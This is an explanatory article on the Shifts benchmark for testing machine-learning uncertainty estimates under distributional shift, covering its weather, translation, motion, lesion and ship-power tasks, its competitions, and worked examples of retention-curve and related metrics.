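# The Shifts dataset: testing uncertainty estimates under real distributional shift

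## What Shifts is and the problem it was built to study

Shifts is a benchmark for comparing machine learning methods, consisting of datasets and a fixed way of scoring models on them. Most benchmarks take their training and test data from the same source, but Shifts takes part of its test data from elsewhere, such as a city or hospital absent from the training data. It scores models jointly on how accurate their predictions are and how well their uncertainty estimates identify the wrong ones.

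The benchmark came out in two parts. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) set three tasks: forecasting temperature and precipitation from tables of weather data, translating English into Russian, and predicting where the vehicles around a self-driving car will go over the next five seconds. Andrey Malinin, the lead author, worked at the Russian technology company Yandex, whose weather, translation and self-driving divisions supplied or annotated the data. His main partners were at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks: marking multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans, and estimating the engine power of a cargo ship. The ship data came from DeepSea, a company that plans fuel-saving routes, and the universities of Basel and Lausanne provided a private set of scans. By then the organisers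 had become the Shifts Project, which the home page of the first competition, Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, describes as an independent international collaboration.

Malinin and his co-authors thought that researchers were testing their methods on the wrong data. Researchers had published many techniques for handling unfamiliar data, but had tested most of them on small tables or small image collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Larger image sets existed, some with artificial noise added. In translation, an annual workshop ran a robustness track on Reddit comments but did not require uncertainty estimates. At the launch of Shifts, Malinin argued that promising results on small image sets often fail to carry over to industrial applications. He gave no figures for this, and Shifts is partly a way to test the claim.

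### Distributional shift, robustness and predictive uncertainty

Developers usually test a model on data held back from training. The test score is a good guide to later performance only if the data in use follow the same distribution as the test data, with the same kinds of case in about the same proportions, and often they do not. Distributional shift is a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on.

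Yandex ran into it on the day it first demonstrated its self-driving cars. Heavy snow had fallen overnight, and the cars had never met snow before. They completed their tasks anyway, according to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge at NeurIPS 2021*, the announcement of the first competition. In the vocabulary of the benchmark the cars were robust. Robustness is how little a model's predictions worsen on shifted data, meaning data from conditions different from those of training. (One good day on a test range is an anecdote, not a measurement.)

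Suppose instead that the snow had made the car's predictions inaccurate. The car's response would then have depended largely on its uncertainty scores. These are numbers that a model attaches to its predictions, and they should be higher when a prediction is more likely to be wrong. If the scores had been high, the car could have slowed down or asked a remote operator for help. Otherwise it would have continued at normal speed, acting on bad predictions.

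Researchers had usually evaluated robustness and uncertainty separately. They measured robustness by comparing a model's error on in-domain data, which come from the same conditions as the training data, with its error on shifted data. They evaluated uncertainty by checking whether the scores could be used to distinguish shifted inputs from in-domain ones. Malinin and colleagues found this second check too narrow. If a model handles a shifted input correctly, its uncertainty score should be low, but the check counts a low score as a miss. The check also counts a high score on any in-domain input as a false alarm, even when the input is of a rare kind that the model gets wrong. Shifts therefore tests whether the score follows the error of each prediction, wherever the input came from.

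The authors give robustness and uncertainty equal weight because they do not expect any model to be robust to everything. In 2021 they argued that real-world conditions vary too much for anyone to collect data covering them all. In 2022 they added the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in learning theory which implies that no method can be best on every possible problem. The 2021 argument is better because the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, most of which look nothing like weather or brain scans. The theorem therefore has little bearing on how robust a model could become to the shifts that a hospital or a shipping company faces.

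### Where uncertainty comes from

A car approaching a T-junction without indicating may turn left or right, and no amount of training data would settle which. This is data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more data would help. A model trained only on dry Moscow streets has this kind of uncertainty when it predicts traffic in a foreign city in the rain. Total uncertainty combines data and knowledge uncertainty.

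A single model has trouble separating uncertainty inherent in the data from uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs. If a classifier gives two outcomes a probability of one half each, the outcomes may in fact be equally likely, or the input may be so unfamiliar that the probabilities mean little. The usual remedy is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ.

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network trained on the same task from different random seeds, so they start with different weights and learn somewhat different functions. The researcher runs every copy on each new input and combines their outputs, usually by averaging. Where training data were plentiful, the copies give nearly the same answer because the data constrain it. Far from the training data, that constraint is missing and their predictions tend to diverge. The spread among the predictions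 is the measure of knowledge uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network several times with different units switched off each time, and treat the runs as members of an ensemble. In the lesion task, for example, the baseline used networks with a dropout rate of 50% and made five runs with each. The method saves training time because it needs only one network, but five runs take about as long as running five networks.

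Both methods can give low knowledge uncertainty when it should be high. If every copy has learned the same misleading pattern from the same training data, they will all make the same mistake and the spread of their predictions will be small. Disagreement between copies is an indirect measure of what the model doesn't know, and its reliability can vary from task to task.

### The scores and how to compute them

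Shifts uses seven scores in its weather task, and several of them come back in later tasks. Take first a regression problem, where the answer is a number such as a temperature. Let the ensemble have $M$ members, and let member $m$ predict a normal distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. Write $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means. The variance of the means is

$$\text{varm} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

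and it measures knowledge uncertainty. Total variance adds the average of the variances that the members predict, which stands for the noise in the task:

$$\text{tvar} = \text{varm} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2$$

Suppose two ensemble members predict means of 10 and 14, each with variance 1. The average of the means is 12 and each mean lies 2 away from it, so the variance of the means is 4. Adding the average predicted variance of 1 gives a total variance of 5, of which 4 is knowledge uncertainty. If both members had predicted a mean of 12 with variance 5, the total variance would still be 5, but knowledge uncertainty would be zero because their predictions would match, and all the variance would be attributed to noise in the quantity.

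In classification the answer is one of several classes, and member $m$ gives a probability $p_{m,k}$ to each class $k$. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the members' probabilities. Two scores measure total uncertainty. Confidence is the largest of the averaged probabilities, and because high confidence should mean low uncertainty, the score is its negative. The other is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely:

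$$\text{conf} = \max_k \bar p_k, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

Mutual information isolates knowledge uncertainty by subtraction. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The other two scores use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when they are identical, and it generally changes if the two swap places:

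$$\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) is the average divergence between members, taken over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Reverse mutual information (RMI) is the average divergence from the averaged prediction to each member:

$$\text{EPKL} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\text{KL}(p_m\,\Vert\,p_n), \qquad \text{RMI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{KL}(\bar p\,\Vert\,p_m)$$

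Mutual information (MI) is the average of $\text{KL}(p_m\,\Vert\,\bar p)$, and reverse mutual information (RMI) gets its name from swapping the two distributions. Expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) is the sum of MI and RMI.

If one classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another outputs (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Each classifier is fairly confident on its own, with an entropy of 0.33. The mutual information is the difference, 0.37. The table compares this pair with two classifiers that both output (0.5, 0.5).

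| Score | One says (0.9, 0.1), the other (0.1, 0.9) | Both say (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative confidence | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | 0.37 | 0 |
| EPKL | 0.88 | 0 |
| RMI | 0.51 | 0 |

Measures of knowledge uncertainty can distinguish the two cases, but measures of total uncertainty cannot, because the averaged prediction is the same in both.

EPKL also works for regression, with normal distributions in place of class probabilities. If all members predict the same variance $\sigma^2$, EPKL equals the variance of their means divided by $\sigma^2$. In the example with predictions of 10 and 14, that is 4 divided by 1, or 4. If the members had each predicted a variance of 4, the variance of the means would still be 4 but EPKL would fall to 1, because a gap of four units matters less when the predicted noise is larger.

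Total uncertainty is the natural score for predicting errors, because errors come from both noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge. Knowledge uncertainty seems better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because noise only interferes with that task.

### The canonical partition

Each Shifts task comes with an official data split, called the canonical partition, which has five parts: a training set, an in-domain and a shifted development set, and an in-domain and a shifted evaluation set. Researchers use the development sets to build and adjust their models, and report final results on the evaluation sets.

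The shifted development and evaluation sets differ from each other as well as from the training data. In vehicle motion prediction, for instance, the training scenes come from Moscow, the shifted development scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, and the shifted evaluation scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. If both sets had the same shift, teams could tune their models to it during development, and the evaluation would measure how well they had done so.

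The main scores are computed on a single pool of in-domain and shifted evaluation data. A model in use receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs mixed together, so its uncertainty scores have to be comparable across both. The main tool is the error-retention curve, which plots the average error against the share of predictions kept as the true answers replace the most uncertain ones.

Third, Shifts assumes that nobody knows in advance, in training or in testing, whether or how the data have shifted. The datasets include labels for the shift, such as climate type in the weather data, but these are meant for analysing results afterwards, not for building models. The first competition partly relaxed this assumption. Participants received the shifted development set with its answers and metadata, so they had one example of a shift to learn from. For the last three weeks they also had the evaluation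 inputs, without answers or labels.

Users can partition the weather and motion data differently from the canonical split, as Malinin and colleagues did with the weather data to separate the effect of a new season from that of a new climate. The choice of partition affects what the results mean. Malinin and colleagues chose shifts that were realistic but large enough that no model would be fully robust to them, because a benchmark on which models made no extra errors would be of little use for testing uncertainty estimates.

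### How Shifts differs from WILDS

The closest relative of Shifts is WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with real distributional shifts that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released in 2020. Six of the datasets contain images, three contain text and one contains molecules. In 2022, Malinin and colleagues called WILDS the most comprehensive resource of its kind, but they criticised the benchmark for evaluating only how well models generalise, although the data could also be used to evaluate their uncertainty. They also objected that it assumes access to domain labels, which record the source of each example, such as the hospital that made an image.

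Some methods rely on domain labels. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, searches for patterns that hold equally well in every labelled domain, on the theory that a pattern that works in five hospitals will probably work in a sixth. The Shifts paper does not test such methods, partly because the dataset has no labels for this purpose and partly because the methods produce no uncertainty estimates.

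The Shifts paper correctly describes its setting as strictly harder, since a model has less information. Whether it is also more realistic depends on the application. A translation service receives sentences with no tag marking them as slang, but a hospital generally knows which scanner produced a scan, and a ship's operator knows the date and the time since the hull was last cleaned. Where such information is available, a method that uses domain labels well could be more practical, and Shifts would not reveal its advantage.

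### Why the baselines are ensembles

The authors built nearly all of the benchmark's baselines on ensembles, mainly because ensembles can both improve predictions on shifted data and estimate uncertainty. A single model may rely on spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but not in the world. Different members pick up different spurious correlations, and averaging their predictions cancels these to some degree. The spread among the members' predictions provides the uncertainty estimate. The authors also valued that ensembles need no information about the shift and fit almost any task with little adaptation, which matters in a benchmark whose data ranges from tables to brain scans.

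An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times the computing of one, in training and again in use. Less demanding alternatives existed in 2021. Some methods estimate uncertainty from a single network, but according to the Shifts paper, these had only recently caught up with ensembles. Others, called Prior Networks, train a single network to imitate an ensemble's output, but in their basic form they need examples of shifted data during training, which Shifts rules out. Using ensembles as the baselines was sensible, but the results mainly show how ensembles compare with single models and with each other, and much less about how they compare with other methods.

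### The two competitions

The first Shifts Challenge ran in 2021 as part of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. It had a track for each of the three original tasks, with prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000 in each. Participants built models from July to October, then received the evaluation inputs and submitted predictions by 7 November. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants from 13 countries took part in the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals went on to the final phase. The organisers named winners in weather and motion prediction but not in translation, because no translation entry beat their baseline.

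The second competition, in 2022, had two tracks, lesion segmentation and ship power (Shifts Project, *Shifts Challenge 2022*, 2022). Participants no longer received the evaluation data. Instead, they submitted their models as Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and the organisers' platform ran them on the hidden data. Shifts Project's *Evaluation procedure* gives patient privacy as the reason, but the change also prevented participants from studying the shifted inputs before submitting, which had been possible in 2021.

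Teams could not use outside data, though they could vary the data they had. A model had to run on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card then four years old, and return each prediction within 800 milliseconds. This restricted the size of ensembles, since each extra member adds to the running time. Each team could make 20 submissions per track on the development data but only three on the evaluation data, which kept teams from working out the hidden answers by trial and error. The submission with the lowest area under the error-retention curve won, and prize candidates had to provide a technical report and code that the organisers could rerun.

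The platform lists 282 participants for the 2022 challenge. That number includes everyone who registered, whether or not they submitted a model, so it is not comparable with the 2021 figure of 50. Shifts Project lists 51 submissions to the first phase of the lesion track and 85 to the second. The ship power track had 42 and 15.

### What is available in 2026

Most of the data remain public, under conditions that differ from part to part.

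| Data | Where | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, translation and motion prediction (2021) | Yandex's own storage, through the project's GitHub page | Non-commercial licence for the parts Yandex produced |
| Lesion scans from Best and Ljubljana (46) | Zenodo, a public research archive | Open, non-commercial licence |
| Lesion scans from Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon (52) | Zenodo | Users must sign a data agreement |
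| Lesion scans from Lausanne (74) | Not released | Scoring only through the organisers |
| Ship power, training and development sets | Zenodo | Open, non-commercial licence |

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a copy of the 46 open lesion scans, which are also on Zenodo as *Shifts Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Dataset Part 2* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022). These include only ten of the 33 training scans. The other 23 are in the other archive, which is available only under the agreement, so results from training on the open scans alone are not comparable with published ones. For the ship data, Zenodo lists versions 1.0 and 2.0 of *Shifts Marine Cargo Vessel Power Consumption Prediction Dataset* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022), both dated 7 September 2022, so a study should state which one it used.

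Yandex promised to host the files for the 2021 tasks "permanently for the foreseeable future", so access depends on one company's storage rather than a public archive. The organisers scheduled the release of the evaluation answers for 30 November 2021, so researchers can score their own models on these tasks without a leaderboard. The code is free to use under an Apache 2.0 licence, but nobody seems to be developing it. The last change was in July 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

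The 2021 leaderboards closed with the competition. For 2022, Malinin and colleagues planned permanent leaderboards on Grand Challenge, a platform for medical-imaging competitions, and promised to publish the evaluation data for the ship task if the leaderboards ever shut. The platform's statistics for the challenge give no closing date and don't show whether it still scores new containers. Anyone who needs a result on the Lausanne scans in 2026 should ask the organisers before starting work, because there is no other way to get one.

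## How retention curves score accuracy and uncertainty together

Most Shifts results are values of R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve, which combines a model's errors and its uncertainty scores in one number. An invented example shows how it works and where it can mislead. Model A forecasts the temperature at five places and is wrong by 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 degrees, so its squared errors are 9, 4, 1, 1 and 0. Its uncertainty scores fall in the same order, from highest for the worst forecast to lowest for the perfect one.

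### Why Shifts does not score robustness and shift detection separately

If the forecasts with squared errors of 9 and 0 are for a climate missing from the training data, and the other three are for familiar climates, the average error is 4.5 on the shifted data and 2 on the in-domain data. A conventional robustness test measures only these two averages.

Conventional tests of uncertainty use ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-domain one. A value of 100% means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 50% is chance. Model A's shifted forecast with an error of 9 has a higher uncertainty score than all three in-domain forecasts, and its shifted forecast with no error has a lower score than all three. The shifted input therefore has the higher score in three of the six possible pairs, which gives Model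 A a ROC-AUC of 50%, although its scores rank its errors perfectly.

It could get 100% only if it were more uncertain about its perfect forecast than about the one that is 2 degrees off. Someone with time to check two forecasts would then check the perfect one and miss the 2-degree error.

Malinin and colleagues described the two tests as "two halves of a common whole". They expected errors to become larger and more frequent as the shift grows, and wanted uncertainty to rise with them. They also reported ROC-AUC beside the joint scores, which is useful for tasks such as detecting when incoming data have changed and the model needs retraining. For temperature forecasts, EPKL was best at telling shifted inputs from in-domain ones, with an ROC-AUC of 80% against 66% for total variance, but total variance was better at picking out acceptable forecasts.

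### Building the error-retention curve

The curve describes a model working with a human expert, who replaces more and more of its predictions with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain predictions.

Without help, model A has an average squared error of 15/5 = 3. The expert first corrects the most uncertain forecast, which removes a squared error of 9 and lowers the average to 6/5 = 1.2. The divisor stays at 5 because corrected forecasts still count, with an error of zero. Further corrections lower the average to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0. The table also includes model B, which has an average error of 1.3 and uninformative uncertainty scores.

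| Share of predictions kept | Model A, average error | Model B, average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Area (R-AUC) | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The trapezium rule, which joins the points with straight lines, gives the area. Each step is 0.2 wide, so model A's area is 0.2 × (3/2 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0/2) = 0.66.

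If model A's scores carried no information, the expert would correct forecasts in random order, and on average the curve would be a straight line from 3 to 0. Its area would be half the average error, or 1.5. Model A's scores already put the largest errors first, which is the ideal order, so 0.66 is the lowest R-AUC possible with these five errors. In the reverse order, the expert would correct the perfect forecast first and the worst one last, and the area would be 2.34, which is worse than the average for random order.

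In general, let $e_i$ be the error of the $i$-th most uncertain of $N$ predictions. Then

$$\text{R-AUC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(i-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)e_i$$

An error's weight grows in equal steps from the most uncertain prediction to the least uncertain. With five predictions, it grows from 0.02 to 0.18.

### A less accurate model with the same score

Model B's errors are on average less than half the size of model A's, yet the two have almost the same R-AUC. The better choice depends on how many forecasts the expert can check. Model B has the lower error until the expert corrects about a quarter of the forecasts, after which model A does.

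The trade-off is deliberate. Malinin and colleagues illustrated a similar case in 2022, in which a model that made worse predictions but ordered them better by uncertainty had the smaller area. They preferred that model because it had the lower error at more retention levels. Something like this happened in the lesion task, where Monte Carlo dropout ensembles segmented shifted scans less accurately than single networks but had a lower R-AUC. A model can also be so accurate that it has lower error than another at every retention level, even if its uncertainty scores are useless.

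R-AUC's weakness is that it weights every retention level equally, from checking nothing to checking everything. Few operators work across that whole range. For all the original tasks, Malinin and colleagues required that a model hand over no more than 5% of its inputs. Interpolating from the table gives an average error, with 95% of predictions kept, of 2.55 for model A and 1.24 for model B, so model B should win easily under that requirement.

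One remedy is to measure only part of the area. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should defer, stops its rejection curve at 50%, because rejecting more can make what remains look better than it is. If the Shifts curves stopped there too, model A's area would be 0.62 and model B's 0.49.

How the area is summed matters when there are few predictions. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) derives the same weights as the formula above for right-or-wrong errors, and warns that a cruder sum can change a comparison. The cruder sum gives each strip the height of its right-hand edge, which adds the average error divided by $2N$ to the area. Model A would then score 0.96 and model B 0.78, turning the near-tie into a clear win for B. On the 1.1 million evaluation rows of the weather task, the difference is negligible. The paper also averages over all possible orders when several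 predictions have the same score, which is sensible for any model with coarse scores.

### The F1-retention curve

Malinin and colleagues raised two concerns about their curve. When most errors are of similar size, the ordering hardly changes the area under it. In regression, once the expert has corrected the large errors, most of the remaining error is measurement noise, which the model could not have predicted. They therefore added a second curve that counts each prediction only as acceptable or not. A prediction is acceptable if its error is no larger than a threshold fixed for the task, such as one degree for temperature.

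Three of model A's forecasts are acceptable on that definition. At each retention level, the curve treats the kept predictions as the ones labelled acceptable and measures how good the labelling is. Precision is the share of kept predictions that are acceptable. Recall is the share of all acceptable predictions that the model keeps. F1 combines them:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

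The last column of the table is for a flawless model, with no error in any of its five forecasts.

| Share kept | Precision, model A | Recall, model A | F1, model A | F1, flawless model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area (F1-AUC) | | | 0.71 | 0.61 |

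Model A cannot score higher than 0.71 with these errors, because its ordering is already perfect. No model can reach 1. Below 60% retention, all of model A's remaining forecasts are good, so discarding more of them lowers recall until it reaches zero.

The flawless model's lower score is a more serious defect. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, worked out the F1-AUC of a perfect ordering when a share $a$ of the predictions is acceptable:

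$$\text{F1-AUC}^{*} = 2a\left[1+\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{a}\right)\right)\right]$$

With perfect ordering, F1-AUC peaks at about 0.71 when 56% of the predictions are acceptable and falls to 0.61 when all of them are. Beyond the peak, a more accurate model therefore gets a lower score even if its ordering is also perfect. With uninformative uncertainty scores, F1-AUC keeps rising with accuracy, so the gap between useless and perfect ordering narrows. When 90% of predictions are acceptable, useless ordering gets 0.59 and perfect ordering gets 0.65.

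F1@95% is the height of the same curve with 95% of the predictions kept. It matches the requirement that a model hand over at most 5% of its inputs, and it avoids the peak because it rises with accuracy until 95% of predictions are acceptable. But it is not very sensitive to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. If 80 of 100 predictions are acceptable, F1@95% is 0.91 when the model hands over five unacceptable ones and about 0.87 when it hands over five at random.

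The two F1 scores together show that the vehicle motion task lies past the peak. Its best ensemble had an F1@95% of 89.7%, which is possible only if 77% to 86% of its predictions were acceptable. In that range, the highest possible F1-AUC is between 66% and 69%. The ensemble scored 65.1% and the single model 65.0%, both close to that limit, so F1-AUC can distinguish methods only slightly on this task.

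In 2022, Malinin and colleagues kept the F1 curve for predicting ship power but dropped it for lesion segmentation, because nobody could say what error would be acceptable.

### Accuracy, ordering and noise

When errors are similar in size, R-AUC mostly measures accuracy. For example, if five squared errors are 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, random ordering gives an area of 1.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.34, so even perfect uncertainty scores would reduce the area by only about a tenth. A model with an average error of 2.6 and useless uncertainty scores would do better, with an area of 1.3. Translation comes closest to this case among the 2021 tasks.

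A direct remedy is to rescale the area. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, had already done this with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how far a curve has moved from the random ordering towards the ideal one:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{model}}}{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{ideal}}}$$

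A ratio of 1 means an ideal ordering, 0 means a random one, and a negative ratio means the uncertainty scores are higher for good predictions than for bad ones. Model A has a PRR of 1 and an average error of 3, while model B has a PRR of 0 and an average error of 1.3. A user learns far more from these figures than from the two areas of 0.66 and 0.65. The 2021 Shifts baselines would have been easier to interpret with this ratio reported alongside R-AUC.

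*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) uses the ratio because it measures the quality of uncertainty estimates separately from accuracy. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), which compares methods for large language models, makes it the main metric because it remains reliable when the proportion of wrong answers changes. But the ratios are not always comparable, because Malinin and Gales replaced rejected predictions with correct ones, as Shifts does, while the language-model comparison and *ReDAct* measure quality only among the predictions that remain.

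Noise at low retention adds little to R-AUC, because the average always covers all $N$ predictions and the few remaining errors are small. Only 0.08 of model A's R-AUC of 0.66 comes from retention levels below 60%. However, noise prevents any model from achieving the ideal ordering, which ranks predictions by their actual errors. Those errors depend partly on things no model can know in advance, such as a faulty thermometer or a sudden gust.

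Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analysed this gap for classifiers that may decline to answer. They bounded the distance between a real classifier and a perfect ordering by five terms: noise in the task, the limits of the model, errors in the ranking, sampling error, and a remainder that includes distributional shift. In their experiments, noise and limited models could account for large gaps. A low PRR may therefore reflect a noisy task rather than poor uncertainty scores.

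They also found that rescaling a model's confidence, a common fix for overconfidence, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order of the predictions. Rescaling also does little to change R-AUC, which depends only on that order.

### The expert who is never wrong

The Shifts retention curve assumes a perfect expert, because every correction brings the error to zero. In the lesion task, the experts who marked the brain scans were not perfect and often disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 across the three public source datasets, on a scale where 1 means identical markings.

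Suppose the expert's forecasts have an average squared error of 2, whichever forecasts the expert takes over. Model A's curve then runs 3, 1.6, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2. The error is lowest when the expert takes over two of the five forecasts, and it rises with each further handover. The Shifts curve cannot show this because it assumes a perfect expert, whose corrections never increase the error. The comparison between models is unaffected, however, because an expert whose error is the same everywhere adds 1 to both areas, which become 1.66 and 1.65.

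The ranking can change if experts struggle with the same cases as the model. For example, both the translation system and the translator may mistranslate a Reddit comment full of unfamiliar slang. A model that passes such cases to the expert gains less than its R-AUC implies.

The curve can also be read without assuming an expert. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) plots the share of all images that the model both accepts and gets wrong. Deferred images count as neither correct nor accepted errors. The numbers are the same as in a Shifts curve for right-or-wrong errors, but here they show how many mistakes go unnoticed. The objection mostly doesn't apply to this reading, although neither reading accounts for the expert's time.

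The benchmark does not cover what happens after a model hands over a case. Malinin and colleagues conceded in 2022 that they had not tested people using the uncertainty estimates to reduce risk, partly because there was little agreement on how to use them. For instance, it was unclear how to show a clinician the uncertainty of every point in a brain scan without distracting from the scan.

### The mix of in-domain and shifted data

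The pooled average depends on how much of the evaluation set is shifted. The shifted share is 51% in the weather task and about a fifth in the motion task, judging for the latter by the published average errors on the shifted part, the unshifted part and the whole set.

The proportion of shifted data can decide which model scores better. Suppose one model has an average error of 1 on in-domain data and 4 on shifted data, while another has 1.5 and 3. With equal amounts of each kind of data, the averages are 2.5 and 2.25, so the second model is better. If only a tenth of the data are shifted, the averages are 1.3 and 1.65, so the first model is better. With uninformative uncertainty, R-AUC is half the average error, so the ranking by R-AUC reverses too.

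No proportion of shifted data is right for every application, and the weather ranking may not predict how models will rank for a developer who expects mostly familiar inputs. Malinin and colleagues partly dealt with this in 2022 by giving R-AUC separately for in-domain and shifted scans in the lesion task. However, separate scores cannot show whether uncertainty estimates are comparable across the two kinds of data, which was the reason for pooling the data. It is safest to report the in-domain, shifted and pooled scores.

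### Other metrics proposed in 2021

Retention curves depend on the order of the uncertainty scores, not their size. Multiplying all of model A's scores by a thousand would leave its R-AUC at 0.66. In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) called this a serious omission, proposed alternatives and tried them on the weather task's temperature baselines.

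The simplest check of whether a model's stated uncertainty is the right size divides the root mean squared error (RMSE) by the root mean variance (RMV), the square root of the average variance the model predicts. The ratio should be close to 1. When it was plotted against retention, the ensemble's ratio was closer to 1 than the single model's. The ratio is a useful supplement to R-AUC because a ship's captain deciding how much spare fuel to carry needs to know the size of the likely error.

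Their second metric sorts predictions into bins by predicted variance and averages the relative gap between RMV and RMSE across the bins. This is the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). It has a loophole: a model that gave every prediction the same variance could score perfectly if that variance matched its average error. Lakara and colleagues therefore combined ENCE with $C_v$, which measures how much the predicted uncertainties vary:

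$$\text{LENCE} = \log\left|\text{ENCE} + \frac{1}{C_v}\right|$$

The ensemble scored 1.30 and the single model 1.68, where lower is better. The sum is hard to interpret, though. For the ensemble, ENCE was 1.08 and $1/C_v$ was 2.58, so the spread of the uncertainties counted for more than twice as much as the calibration error. Nothing in the definition justifies that balance, so ENCE and $C_v$ are clearer when reported separately.

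The most striking results were for a new uncertainty score, LL-Fisher uncertainty (LL-FU):

$$\text{LL-FU} = \max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)\right) + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

On the development data, replacing total variance with LL-FU lowered the ensemble's R-AUC from 1.27 to 0.58 and raised its F1-AUC from 0.52 to 0.70. Both improvements look suspiciously large. Lakara and colleagues call $x$ a prediction, but in the log-loss from which they took the formula, $x$ is the observed value and $\mu$ is the predicted mean. If they used the observed temperature, the score includes the error it is supposed to predict and cannot be computed until the temperature is known.

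The F1-AUC supports this suspicion. No model can score above about 0.71, however accurate it is, and scoring 0.70 would require ranking errors almost perfectly, even though they are partly noise. LL-FU should not count as evidence that a better uncertainty score exists for this task.

They also proposed the mean weighted squared error, which multiplies each squared error by the prediction's uncertainty, but only as a secondary aid. A low value does not mean that a model is good, because confident mistakes and confident correct predictions both give low products.

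### Risk-coverage curves

Research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, typically plots selective risk against coverage in a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of predictions that the model keeps, the same as retention. Selective risk is the total error of the kept predictions divided by the number kept, whereas Shifts divides that error by the total number of predictions.

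Model A's selective risk is 3, 1.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0 when it keeps five, four, three, two and one predictions. For a finite set, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the average of these values, which is 1.13. Model B's selective risk stays at 1.3 however many predictions it keeps, because rejecting predictions at random does not improve the ones that remain. Model A is clearly better on AURC, but the two models have the same R-AUC.

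The two metrics disagree because AURC puts far more weight than R-AUC on errors made with high confidence. At low coverage only a few predictions remain, so one mistake is a large share of them. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in the most confident one counts about eleven times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking under AURC, and twice as much under R-AUC.

Traub and colleagues consider this weighting a flaw. They argue that selective risk applies to predictions that have already passed a fixed threshold, so averaging it over all thresholds is a mistake. In their example, they compare two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the other had the better AURC because of a few confident failures out of 446, on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

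A proposed metric, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), averages generalized risk, which divides by the total number of predictions. In a comparison of 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, switching to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

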